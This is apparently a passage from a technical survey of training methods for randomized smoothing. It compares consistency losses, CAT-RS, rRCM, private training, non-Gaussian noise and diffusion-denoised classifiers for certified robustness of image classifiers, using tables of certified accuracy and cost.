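Plain consistency can reward a network for predicting the wrong class more consistently, because the consistency term contains no label. CAT-RS largely avoids this problem. Every term in L_low pulls the prediction towards the true class. The target in L_high can be wrong, but that loss rarely applies to images the network misclassifies. No gradient passes through J, so training does not push the network towards mistakes that would turn off L_high.

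The difference is largest on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes:

| σ and training | ACR | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, augmentation | 0.228 | 48.9% | 20.9% |
| 0.25, consistency | 0.263 | 39.3% | 26.9% |
| 0.25, CAT-RS | 0.312 | 48.2% | 31.7% |
| 0.5, augmentation | 0.259 | 36.5% | 20.4% |
| 0.5, consistency | 0.275 | 24.3% | 18.5% |
| 0.5, CAT-RS | 0.368 | 35.8% | 25.7% |

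Plain consistency lowers clean accuracy by 10 to 12 points, while CAT-RS lowers it by less than one. Some of this drop may come from the choice of λ, since Jeong and colleagues reused the best values from CIFAR-10. On MNIST, where they varied λ for both methods, the gap was smaller. At σ = 1.0 and a clean accuracy of about 95%, CAT-RS certified 45.3% of images at radius 2.0 and plain consistency certified 41.9%.

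Removing parts of the loss shows that the adjustment for difficulty contributes little. Jeong and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, with a ResNet-20 and 1,000 test images:

| Loss | ACR | Clean accuracy | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 0.523 | 66.2% | 21.3% |
| L_low only | 0.508 | 67.0% | 20.4% |
| Augmentation, with L_high on every image | 0.694 | 62.4% | 34.4% |
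| L_low, with L_high on every image | 0.706 | 59.7% | 35.5% |
| Full CAT-RS | 0.710 | 57.7% | 36.2% |

Adding L_high to ordinary augmentation produces 0.171 of the total ACR gain of 0.187. Adjusting the losses for difficulty adds the other 0.016 but lowers clean accuracy by 4.7 points, whereas a method meant to protect hard images should raise it.

Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in the larger ResNet-110. Under CAT-RS at σ = 0.5, the average training gradient was 4.3 times as large for easy images as for hard ones, whereas under plain consistency and augmentation it was larger for hard images. At the three noise levels, CAT-RS had clean accuracy 5.0, 6.4 and 8.3 points lower than augmentation that also used four noisy copies. CAT-RS therefore seems to give too little weight to hard images, even though it no longer rewards consistent mistakes on them.

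*Dual Randomized Smoothing* also varies the consistency weight by image, but it uses the consistency loss to train a second network, which chooses the smoothing noise for each input. The loss keeps that choice stable when the input changes. A stronger version of the weight is meant to give the choice of noise a larger certified radius, but it risks over-regularizing the network. A weaker version is meant to give only the necessary radius.

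### Agreement between internal features

Lei and colleagues pre-train their robust representation consistency model (rRCM), a vision transformer, to produce similar internal features for different noisy versions of an image. This long stage uses no labels, and a shorter fine-tuning stage then uses labels to teach the model the classes.

The choice of which versions to pair comes from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in small steps. In the deterministic form of this process, each starting point follows its own path to a clean image, and the paths never cross. Lei and colleagues therefore treat neighbouring points on a path as two versions of the same image. Finding the exact path would require a trained diffusion model, so they approximate it by adding the same noise vector ε to an image x at two strengths, t and a slightly smaller t′, giving x + tε and x + t′ε.

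Let z(·) be the network's feature vector, scaled to length 1. For image i in a batch, the pre-training loss is

−log [exp(z(x_i + tε_i)·z(x_i + t′ε_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(z(x_i + tε_i)·z(x_j + t′ε_j)/τ)],

where the sum runs over all images in the batch and τ = 0.2. The loss is low when the features of x_i + tε_i are much closer to those of its partner than to those of other images. A network that gave every image the same features would have a loss of log 4,096, or 8.3, with the ImageNet batch size of 4,096. The comparison with other images thus penalizes the constant solution that plain consistency allows.

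A second loss of the same form compares two clean versions of an image that differ in crop and colour. Without this loss, the network tended to learn trivial features. The target features for the clean pairs come from a copy of the network that uses a running average of its weights, while those for the noisy pairs come from the current network, with no gradient passing through them.

The noise strength t ranges from almost zero to 80, far above any noise level used for smoothing, so a chain of small steps connects heavily corrupted images to clean ones. Pairing noisy images directly with clean ones, as stability training does, gave lower certified accuracy, especially under heavy noise.

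The features were fairly stable under noise even before fine-tuning. Lei and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of clean CIFAR-10 images. It was 87.9% accurate on clean images, 65.9% on images with noise at σ = 0.5, and 50.8% at σ = 1.0.

Fine-tuning uses the labels together with Jeong and Shin's consistency loss, which compares two noisy copies of each image. The copies have independent noise at the same σ because certification also uses independent noise. The consistency weight is 10 at σ = 0.25 and 20 at the other levels, and the entropy weight is 0.5. Each σ has its own fine-tuned network.

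### Results and cost of the representation model

The table compares rRCM with Jeong and Shin's ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The base and deep versions of rRCM have 90 and 177 million parameters. All figures are certified accuracies in percent, measured on 500 images:

| σ and network | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, rRCM base | 76.8 | 63.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25, rRCM deep | 77.4 | 64.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
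| 0.5, consistency | 55.0 | 50.2 | 44.0 | 34.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, rRCM base | 67.2 | 56.6 | 45.6 | 34.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, rRCM deep | 68.2 | 59.2 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0, consistency | 41.6 | 37.4 | 32.6 | 28.0 | 24.2 | 21.0 |
| 1.0, rRCM base | 53.2 | 46.2 | 39.6 | 34.8 | 28.0 | 22.6 |
| 1.0, rRCM deep | 57.2 | 51.0 | 43.4 | 37.2 | 32.6 | 25.0 |

The base model gains about 12 points of clean accuracy at both noise levels, but the advantage shrinks as the radius grows and, at σ = 0.5, disappears by radius 1.5. At the largest listed radius, the deep model still leads by about 5 points at σ = 0.5 and by 4 points at σ = 1.0.

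On CIFAR-10, Lei and colleagues report only the base model:

| σ and network | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, consistency | 75.8 | 67.6 | 58.1 | 46.7 | 0 |
| 0.25, rRCM base | 83.6 | 73.4 | 61.4 | 45.8 | 0 |
| 0.5, consistency | 64.3 | 57.5 | 50.6 | 43.2 | 36.2 |
| 0.5, rRCM base | 68.6 | 62.2 | 52.0 | 44.4 | 36.4 |
| 1.0, consistency | 46.3 | 42.2 | 38.1 | 34.3 | 30.0 |
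| 1.0, rRCM base | 50.0 | 44.6 | 40.8 | 35.6 | 29.6 |

At equal noise, the gain is again largest at small radii, and the two methods are nearly equal at the largest listed radius. The best rRCM results on CIFAR-10 at radii 0.75 and 1.0 (48.0% and 39.2%) come from networks fine-tuned with twice the smoothing noise. The result at radius 1.0 comes from a network fine-tuned at σ = 1.0 and smoothed with σ = 0.5, while the matched network certified 36.4%. This agrees with the earlier finding that too much training noise does less harm than too little. On ImageNet, no mismatched combination beat the best matched one at any listed radius.

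Certifying an ImageNet image with 100,000 noisy copies took 53 seconds with the base model, 101 seconds with the deep model and 80 seconds with the older ResNet-50. Lei and colleagues attribute the base model's advantage to faster software. Reducing the number of copies to 10,000 cut the base model's time to 6 seconds and lowered certified accuracy by at most one point. A classifier that removes the noise with a diffusion model took nearly four minutes with the same number of copies. On CIFAR-10, rRCM took 16 seconds per image, four times as long as the older network.

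Pre-training takes much more compute. On ImageNet it runs for 600,000 steps of 4,096 images, or about 1,900 passes through the training set, with four versions of each image per step. Jeong and Shin's training took 90 passes with two versions. The CIFAR-10 model needs about 12,000 passes, compared with 150 for Jeong and Shin.

It is hard to tell how much of rRCM's gain comes from consistent features, because it also has a different architecture, more parameters and far more training. One control supports the choice of pairs. Lei and colleagues pre-trained a transformer of the same size with MoCo-v3, an established contrastive method, and added Gaussian noise to its training images. After the same fine-tuning, this transformer had much lower certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 than rRCM at every radius. The paper's ablations did not vary the fine-tuning loss, so they do not show what the consistency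 term adds after pre-training.

Lei and colleagues acknowledge a limit to pairing points on the same path. Under heavy noise, a noisy image may lie on a path that leads to a different clean image. Its features should then resemble those of the original image without matching them exactly.

### Agreement under noise in private training

PixelDP used differential privacy to limit the effect of changing pixels in a test image. Differentially private training instead limits the effect of any one training example on the trained network, so the network reveals little about that example. *Augment then Smooth* (Wu, Ashari Ghomi et al., 2023) combines such training with randomized smoothing.

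The standard private training method computes a separate gradient for each example and shortens any gradient longer than C to length C. It then adds Gaussian noise, scaled to C, to the sum of these gradients. This noise enters the weight update and is separate from the noise added to the images.

Using several noisy copies of an image could increase its influence on the network. If the method clipped the gradients of five copies separately and added them up, one image could contribute up to 5C. Wu and colleagues instead average the gradients first and clip the average:

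clip_C[(1/(n + 1)) Σ_j ∇L(x_j, y)].

Here x_0 is the clean image and x_1 to x_n are its noisy copies. Clipping caps the image's total contribution at C, whatever n is, so extra copies don't increase the privacy loss. They take more time and memory, because private training requires a separate gradient for each example.

Wu and colleagues also tested a stability loss,

Σ_j [−log F_y(x_j) + λ KL(F(x) ‖ F(x_j))].

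This method applies the label loss to the noisy copies as well as the clean image, unlike ordinary stability training, so it tests what the stability term adds to noise augmentation. All the private networks had the same privacy guarantee. Wu and colleagues trained a small network from scratch for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and fine-tuned a vision transformer already trained on ImageNet for CIFAR-10.

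Training on noisy copies helped greatly. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at radius 0.25 rose from 3.3% to 41.8%. The stability term added almost nothing, as these ACRs show:

| Dataset and training | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, noise only | 0.735 | 1.246 | 1.262 |
| MNIST, with stability | 0.738 | 1.248 | 1.262 |
| Fashion-MNIST, noise only | 0.545 | 0.879 | 1.101 |
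| Fashion-MNIST, with stability | 0.551 | 0.876 | 1.084 |
| CIFAR-10, noise only | 0.246 | 0.288 | 0.299 |
| CIFAR-10, with stability | 0.246 | 0.282 | 0.294 |

At radius 0.25, the stability term changed certified accuracy by less than one point in every case and usually lowered it. Wu and colleagues added consistency regularization to the noisy training, but it did not improve certified accuracy either. SmoothAdv and MACER brought no reliable gain, so private training itself is probably the cause. Clipping may be the reason, because the label loss and any added loss share the same maximum gradient length, so strengthening one limits how much the other can contribute.

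Wu and colleagues recommend noise alone for training from scratch but suggest adding the stability term when fine-tuning a pre-trained network. They base that suggestion on a rise of 0.5 to 1.1 points in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they measured accuracy without smoothing, so the rise is not evidence of a better smoothed classifier.

### Noise that is not Gaussian

Other noise distributions suit guarantees in ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute pixel changes. They also change how useful it is for a classifier's predictions to agree across noisy copies of an input.

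For Laplace noise with scale b, the probability density is proportional to exp(−‖ε‖₁/b). Moving the image by δ multiplies the density at any point by at most exp(‖δ‖₁/b), so the combined probability of the other classes, 1 − p_A, grows by at most that factor. It stays below 1/2 as long as

‖δ‖₁ < −b log(2(1 − p_A)).

Uniform noise between −w and w in each coordinate fills a cube with sides of length 2w. Shifting the cube by δ uncovers at most a fraction ‖δ‖₁/(2w) of the original. The leading class can lose at most that fraction of the votes, so its certified ℓ₁ radius is 2w(p_A − 1/2).

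The Gaussian radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) also holds in ℓ1 distance, because the ℓ2 length of a change never exceeds its ℓ1 length. With a standard deviation of 0.5 per pixel for each type of noise, the ℓ1 radii are:

| p_A | Gaussian | Laplace | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.38 | 0.85 |
| 0.999 | 1.55 | 2.20 | 0.86 |

Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.82 to the Laplace radius but less than 0.02 to the uniform one. Under uniform noise, correcting one more noisy copy adds the same amount to the radius whether the network already classifies 60% or 99% of the copies correctly. A loss that pushes accuracy on noisy copies of easy images toward 100% can therefore increase the radius less under uniform noise than under Gaussian or Laplace noise.

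Agreement losses can still help with uniform noise by raising p_A on images with less certain predictions. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) compares the three distributions on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Uniform noise gave the best ℓ1 guarantees when the networks had the same accuracy on noisy training images. Stability training with λ = 6, the weight Carmon and colleagues used, tended to do best among four training methods and improved on noise augmentation alone.

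In *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, Levine and Feizi (2021) replace additive noise with a method that randomly divides the range of possible inputs into pieces and gives the network the centre of the piece that contains the image. Because the randomness does not have to be independent from pixel to pixel, the votes can be calculated exactly with a manageable number of predictions. The guarantees are therefore certain rather than probabilistic, and they were substantially larger than earlier ℓ1 guarantees on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

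Gaussian smoothing can also guarantee robustness when the change to each pixel value is limited. On CIFAR-10, changing every value by at most 2/255 moves an image by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.435. At σ = 0.25, Jeong and colleagues certified 47.8% of images against such changes with noise augmentation, 60.7% with plain consistency and 61.4% with CAT-RS.

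## Denoisers and large pretrained models as base classifiers

All the methods so far train the classifier itself to classify noisy images. The alternative is to remove the noise first and pass the denoised image to an ordinary classifier, which someone may already have trained on clean images at great expense.

### Denoised smoothing

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, build the base classifier from two networks in sequence:

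f(x + ε) = classify(denoise(x + ε)).

The denoiser estimates the clean image from the noisy one. Smoothing and certification are unchanged because the theorem holds for any base classifier f. The guarantee covers only the combination of denoiser and classifier, and the ordinary classifier on its own is as easy to attack as before.

Earlier denoising defences tried to remove the attacker's perturbation before classifying the image, and stronger attacks broke them. In denoised smoothing, the denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added. PixelDP's ImageNet network also had an auto-encoder in front of the classifier, but Lecuyer and colleagues then fine-tuned the classifier, which denoised smoothing is meant to avoid.

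Salman and colleagues tried two losses for the denoiser. The usual one is the squared pixel difference between the denoised and clean images. The other, a stability loss, applies stability training to the denoiser by using the cross-entropy between the classifier's prediction on the denoised image and the class it predicts for the clean image. The classifier's weights are fixed, so training cannot lower this loss by changing the target. The stability loss left strange artefacts in the images but gave higher certified accuracy.

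The second loss needs gradients from the classifier, which the user of an online service cannot obtain. In that case they trained the denoiser against substitute classifiers. The table gives certified accuracy in percent:

| Base classifier | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no denoiser | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
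| Denoiser trained on substitutes | 20 | 13 | 10 | 31 | 12 | 4 |
| Denoiser trained on the classifier itself | 41 | 19 | 13 | 33 | 14 | 6 |
| Noise augmentation | 45 | 21 | 13 | 52 | 39 | 29 |

With access to the classifier, the denoiser came within 4 points of noise augmentation on CIFAR-10 but fell 19 to 25 points short on ImageNet. Training a denoiser from scratch with the stability loss took too much compute on ImageNet, so Salman and colleagues used the loss there only to fine-tune a denoiser already trained to minimize pixel differences. They regarded noise augmentation as an upper limit for their method.

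### Diffusion models as denoisers

Two years later, a better denoiser overturned that limit. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a pretrained diffusion model. During training, such a model sees mixtures √s·x + √(1 − s)·ε of an image and standard Gaussian noise, for many values of s between 0 and 1, and learns to recover the image. Using it in a base classifier takes four steps:

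1. Rescale the noisy image from the 0 to 1 range to the model's range of −1 to 1. The noise then has a standard deviation of 2σ.
2. Multiply the result by √s, with s = 1/(1 + 4σ²), so that it has the form of a training mixture. At σ = 0.5, s is 0.5.
3. Run the diffusion model once and take its estimate of the clean image.
4. Classify that estimate.

A diffusion model generates an image from scratch by running hundreds of times and adding a little fresh noise after each run. When used for denoising, this procedure gave sharper images but often added details from another class. A single run gives a blurry image that is usually more faithful. A newer sampler that adds no fresh noise worked better than both. At σ = 1.0, it raised a Wide ResNet's accuracy on denoised images from 36% to 54%, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times for each noisy copy.

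A denoiser also learns more from a wide range of noise levels than from a single one, although matched noise is a sensible default for a classifier. Carlini and colleagues trained one denoiser only on noise at σ = 0.5, and a classifier recognized 60% of the images denoised at that level. Adding training noise at 0.25 and 1.0 raised this to 68%, and using the full range of a standard diffusion model raised it to 72%. One denoiser can also serve every σ, whereas noise augmentation usually needs a separate network for each.

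On ImageNet, the best certified accuracies at any σ were:

| Base classifier | Parameters | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, augmentation | 26 million | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| ResNet-50, consistency | 26 million | 50% | 44% | 34% | 24% | 17% |
| Diffusion model and BEiT transformer | 857 million | 71% | 54% | 38% | 30% | 13% |

The comparison is uneven. The denoised classifier has 33 times as many parameters, and its transformer was trained on a larger dataset than ImageNet. However, it used only 10,000 noisy copies per certificate instead of 100,000, which lowers the largest radius it can certify from 3.8σ to 3.2σ. Its advantage shrinks as the radius grows and is gone by radius 3.0. Carlini and colleagues suspect that under heavy noise the diffusion model sometimes fills in features of the wrong class, which they call hallucination.

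### Fairer comparisons

On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues also used a Wide ResNet that had seen no other data. The first two rows below are the results that Sun and colleagues measured for ResNet-110:

| Base classifier | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, four copies | 81.3% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 34.0% | 23.8% |
| Consistency | 75.8% | 67.4% | 57.5% | 46.0% | 35.9% |
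| Denoiser and Wide ResNet | 83.8% | 70.6% | 55.7% | 40.0% | 26.1% |
| The same, fine-tuned | 85.9% | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% | 36.4% |
| Denoiser and vision transformer (extra data) | 88.1% | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| The same, fine-tuned | 91.2% | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |

Without extra data or fine-tuning, the denoised classifier beats noise augmentation at every radius but loses to consistency regularization from radius 0.5 upwards.

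Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, held the classifier constant. They took one pretrained vision transformer and either trained it on noise, trained it with their earlier consistency loss, or put a diffusion model in front of it:

| σ and base classifier | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, augmentation | 87.0% | 55.3% | – | – |
| 0.25, consistency | 84.9% | 60.7% | – | – |
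| 0.25, denoiser | 89.5% | 59.8% | – | – |
| 0.5, augmentation | 69.9% | 45.9% | 24.4% | 6.0% |
| 0.5, consistency | 67.7% | 49.2% | 31.2% | 13.1% |
| 0.5, denoiser | 75.3% | 50.6% | 31.0% | 14.3% |
| 1.0, augmentation | 42.2% | 27.9% | 16.9% | 9.0% |
| 1.0, consistency | 43.1% | 31.1% | 22.3% | 14.6% |
| 1.0, denoiser | 48.6% | 32.5% | 21.9% | 11.8% |

The denoiser beats augmentation throughout. It has 5 to 8 points more clean accuracy than consistency regularization but no clear advantage at larger radii. Even this comparison may overstate the denoiser's advantage, because the noise-trained transformers seem undertrained. At σ = 1.0, the transformer trained with augmentation reached 42% clean accuracy, while the much smaller ResNet-110 reached 47% in the 2020 experiments.

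### Why training under noise returns

The denoiser's output is not quite a natural image. If the diffusion model estimates the noise as ε̂ when it was really ε, the denoised image is

x + σ(ε − ε̂).

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* derives this formula and describes the problem as covariate shift, a difference between the inputs a classifier was trained on and those it receives. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between clean and denoised images grew steadily with σ.

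The obvious remedy is to fine-tune the classifier on denoised images with their true labels. Since the denoiser is part of f, this is Gaussian noise augmentation with the first layers frozen. The loss is still −log F_y(x + ε), and the argument from Jensen's inequality still applies, with the same weaknesses.

Fine-tuning helped the Wide ResNet most, adding 8 points at radius 0.5 and 10 at radius 1.0. The vision transformer gained only about 3 points at each radius, probably because it already handled denoised images better.

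The covariate-shift paper goes further and trains on noise that the denoiser handles badly:

1. Draw a noise vector, add it to the image and denoise the result.
2. Compute how the classification loss changes with each value of the noise, passing the gradient back through the denoiser.
3. Move every noise value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Denoise the image again with the altered noise, and train the classifier on the result.

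On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, step 3 changes each pixel value by 0.05, which moves the noisy image a distance of 2.8, a tenth of the length of the noise itself. CAT-RS also searches for harmful noise, but without a denoiser. The certified accuracies at σ = 0.5 were:

| Dataset and fine-tuning | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 62.0% | 39.8% | 23.0% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10, random noise | 72.8% | 55.8% | 42.8% | 26.8% |
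| CIFAR-10, harmful noise | 75.2% | 62.8% | 46.6% | 32.0% |
| ImageNet, none | 73% | 62% | 54% | 40% |
| ImageNet, random noise | 76% | 68% | 59% | 49% |
| ImageNet, harmful noise | 79% | 74% | 64% | 56% |

On CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 20 of the 24 points gained at radius 1.0, and the harmful noise adds the other 4. The result is about 10 points above consistency regularization on the same ResNet-110. At σ = 0.25, the method barely beat consistency regularization.

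The samples are small, with 500 images for CIFAR-10 and 100 for ImageNet, so a single ImageNet image changes the result by one percentage point. Fine-tuning clearly helps, but it is less certain that harmful noise adds a further benefit.

### Agreement losses with a denoiser

Jeong and Shin fine-tune the denoiser instead of the classifier. They add an anti-consistency loss in place of their consistency loss. It has the opposite purpose and suits the way they combine noise levels. The combined classifier first takes a vote at σ = 1.0 and returns the winning class if its share is clearly above one half. Otherwise it repeats the vote at σ = 0.5 and then, if needed, at σ = 0.25. The certified radius must also be small enough that no vote at a higher noise level could start to return a different class.

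In this scheme, a confident mistake ends the process, while an uncertain one does little harm because the image moves on to a lighter noise level. The anti-consistency loss therefore applies only when the base classifier gives two noisy copies the same wrong class, a mistake that ordinary consistency regularization can reward. In that case, the loss adds the penalty ‖F(x + ε₂)‖², which is smallest when the second prediction is spread evenly over the classes. A further term is meant to keep the first prediction from changing, but as written it is always zero and has no gradient.

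As intended, the loss reduced confident mistakes on CIFAR-10 from 14.5% to 11.4% of images and raised clean accuracy from 80.5% to 83.9%, but it also lowered certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 21.7% to 19.8%. The full method adds a squared-error loss against the true label, which raised certified accuracy at that radius to 25.0% but increased confident mistakes to 16.8%.

Combining noise levels had a larger effect than either loss. On ImageNet, it raised clean accuracy from 31% at σ = 1.0 alone to 69% and slightly raised certified accuracy at radius 2.0. It works less well without a shared denoiser. Jeong and Shin used consistency regularization to train a separate CIFAR-10 network at each noise level, and when they combined the networks, clean accuracy was only 58%.

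Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) introduce FT-CADIS in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*. The method adapts CAT-RS to denoised images and includes a loss closer to consistency regularization. The label loss skips any denoised copy that the classifier mislabels, on the assumption that the denoiser has hallucinated another class. If the classifier labels every copy of an image correctly, a second loss searches for small harmful changes to the copies and pulls the resulting prediction towards the mean prediction over the unaltered copies.

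On ImageNet, FT-CADIS trains only 0.9 million parameters, about 1% of the classifier's total. It certified 60.1% of images at radius 1.0 and 39.4% at radius 2.0. Carlini and colleagues certified 54.3% and 29.5% with a classifier more than three times as large.

Little of this gain comes from agreement with the mean prediction. When Jang and colleagues replaced that target with the true label on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, ACR fell only from 0.806 to 0.802. Restricting the second loss to images the classifier already gets right matters far more. Without the restriction, at σ = 1.0, certified accuracy was 10% to 11% at every radius listed, about what a constant classifier would get. Skipping the misclassified copies brought a familiar trade-off, raising certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 21.9% to 23.7% but lowering clean accuracy from 52.4% to 48.1%.

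### Laplace-bridged smoothing

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* aims to do without both noise training and a denoiser. It never runs the network on a noisy image:

1. Run the network once on the clean image, and compute how its final features change with each pixel value.
2. Treat the features as a linear function of the pixels. Gaussian noise in the image then gives the class scores a Gaussian distribution centred on the clean scores, which the method widens to allow for uncertainty in the last layer's weights.
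3. Replace this with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of class probabilities. The formula that converts one into the other is called the Laplace bridge.
4. Draw 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution and count how often the leading class has the highest probability. Convert the count into a lower bound and a radius, as CERTIFY does.

With clean-trained networks and σ = 0.5, the paper reports certified accuracy of 85.4% at radius 0 and 75.2% at radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10, and 67.0% and 46.5% on ImageNet. Certification time fell from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and from 124 to 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image. On a Raspberry Pi, it fell from 691 to 1.4 seconds for one network.

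The method is fast, but its guarantee depends on approximations that fail at this noise level. Step 2 assumes that the features are linear over the full noise range. A theorem bounds the error in step 3 when the class scores vary little under noise, but the bound contains an unspecified constant, and the radius does not account for it. The confidence interval in step 4 covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution.

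In the paper's own comparison, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.4% with the new method but only 8.4% when ordinary smoothing counted the votes of clean-trained networks on real noisy images. For most test images, the new method therefore certifies a class that does not win the real vote, and the smoothing theorem does not apply to such a class.

The earlier two-class example, whose margin falls linearly from 5 to zero, shows how the error arises. This network is linear, so step 2 is exact. At σ = 0.5, p_A is 0.66 and the certified radius is 0.2, which is the true distance to the boundary. Step 3 replaces 0.66 with about 0.995 (ignoring uncertainty in the weights), which raises the computed radius to 1.3, even though an attacker could change the answer at 0.2. The paper's accuracies are therefore estimates, not certificates in the sense of Cohen and colleagues, and they do not show that smoothing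 works without noise training.

### Training cost and cost per prediction

Denoised smoothing also relies on training with noise, because the diffusion model's developers trained it on noisy images. The user doesn't need to train a classifier on noise, but has to run a much larger model on every noisy copy of the input.

For small images, slower certification soon offsets the training time saved by using pretrained models. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model and vision transformer of Carlini and colleagues process 825 noisy copies per second, so each certificate takes about two minutes, compared with 15 seconds for ResNet-110. The extra time cancels the 4.6 hours saved on noise augmentation after about 160 certificates, or the 8.7 hours saved on consistency regularization after about 300. The denoiser also ran on a newer and faster graphics card, so on equal hardware it would take fewer certificates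 to cancel the saving.

Classifying 10,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet image takes nearly four minutes with a diffusion model and about 8 seconds with a ResNet-50. The diffusion-based classifier is much more accurate, however, and noise augmentation has not brought a ResNet-50 close to it. The robust representation consistency model is a compromise. It has no denoiser and comes within about 3 points of the original diffusion method at radius 1.0, but it needs a very long pre-training stage.

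Training the whole classifier on noise still makes sense when prediction must take little compute, the images are small and σ is fixed in advance. In that case, consistency regularization is worth the extra training time. When accuracy on large images matters more than speed, a pretrained classifier with a diffusion model to denoise its inputs is the better starting point. Noise augmentation is then a short fine-tuning stage, which on ImageNet can update only about 1% of the classifier's parameters.
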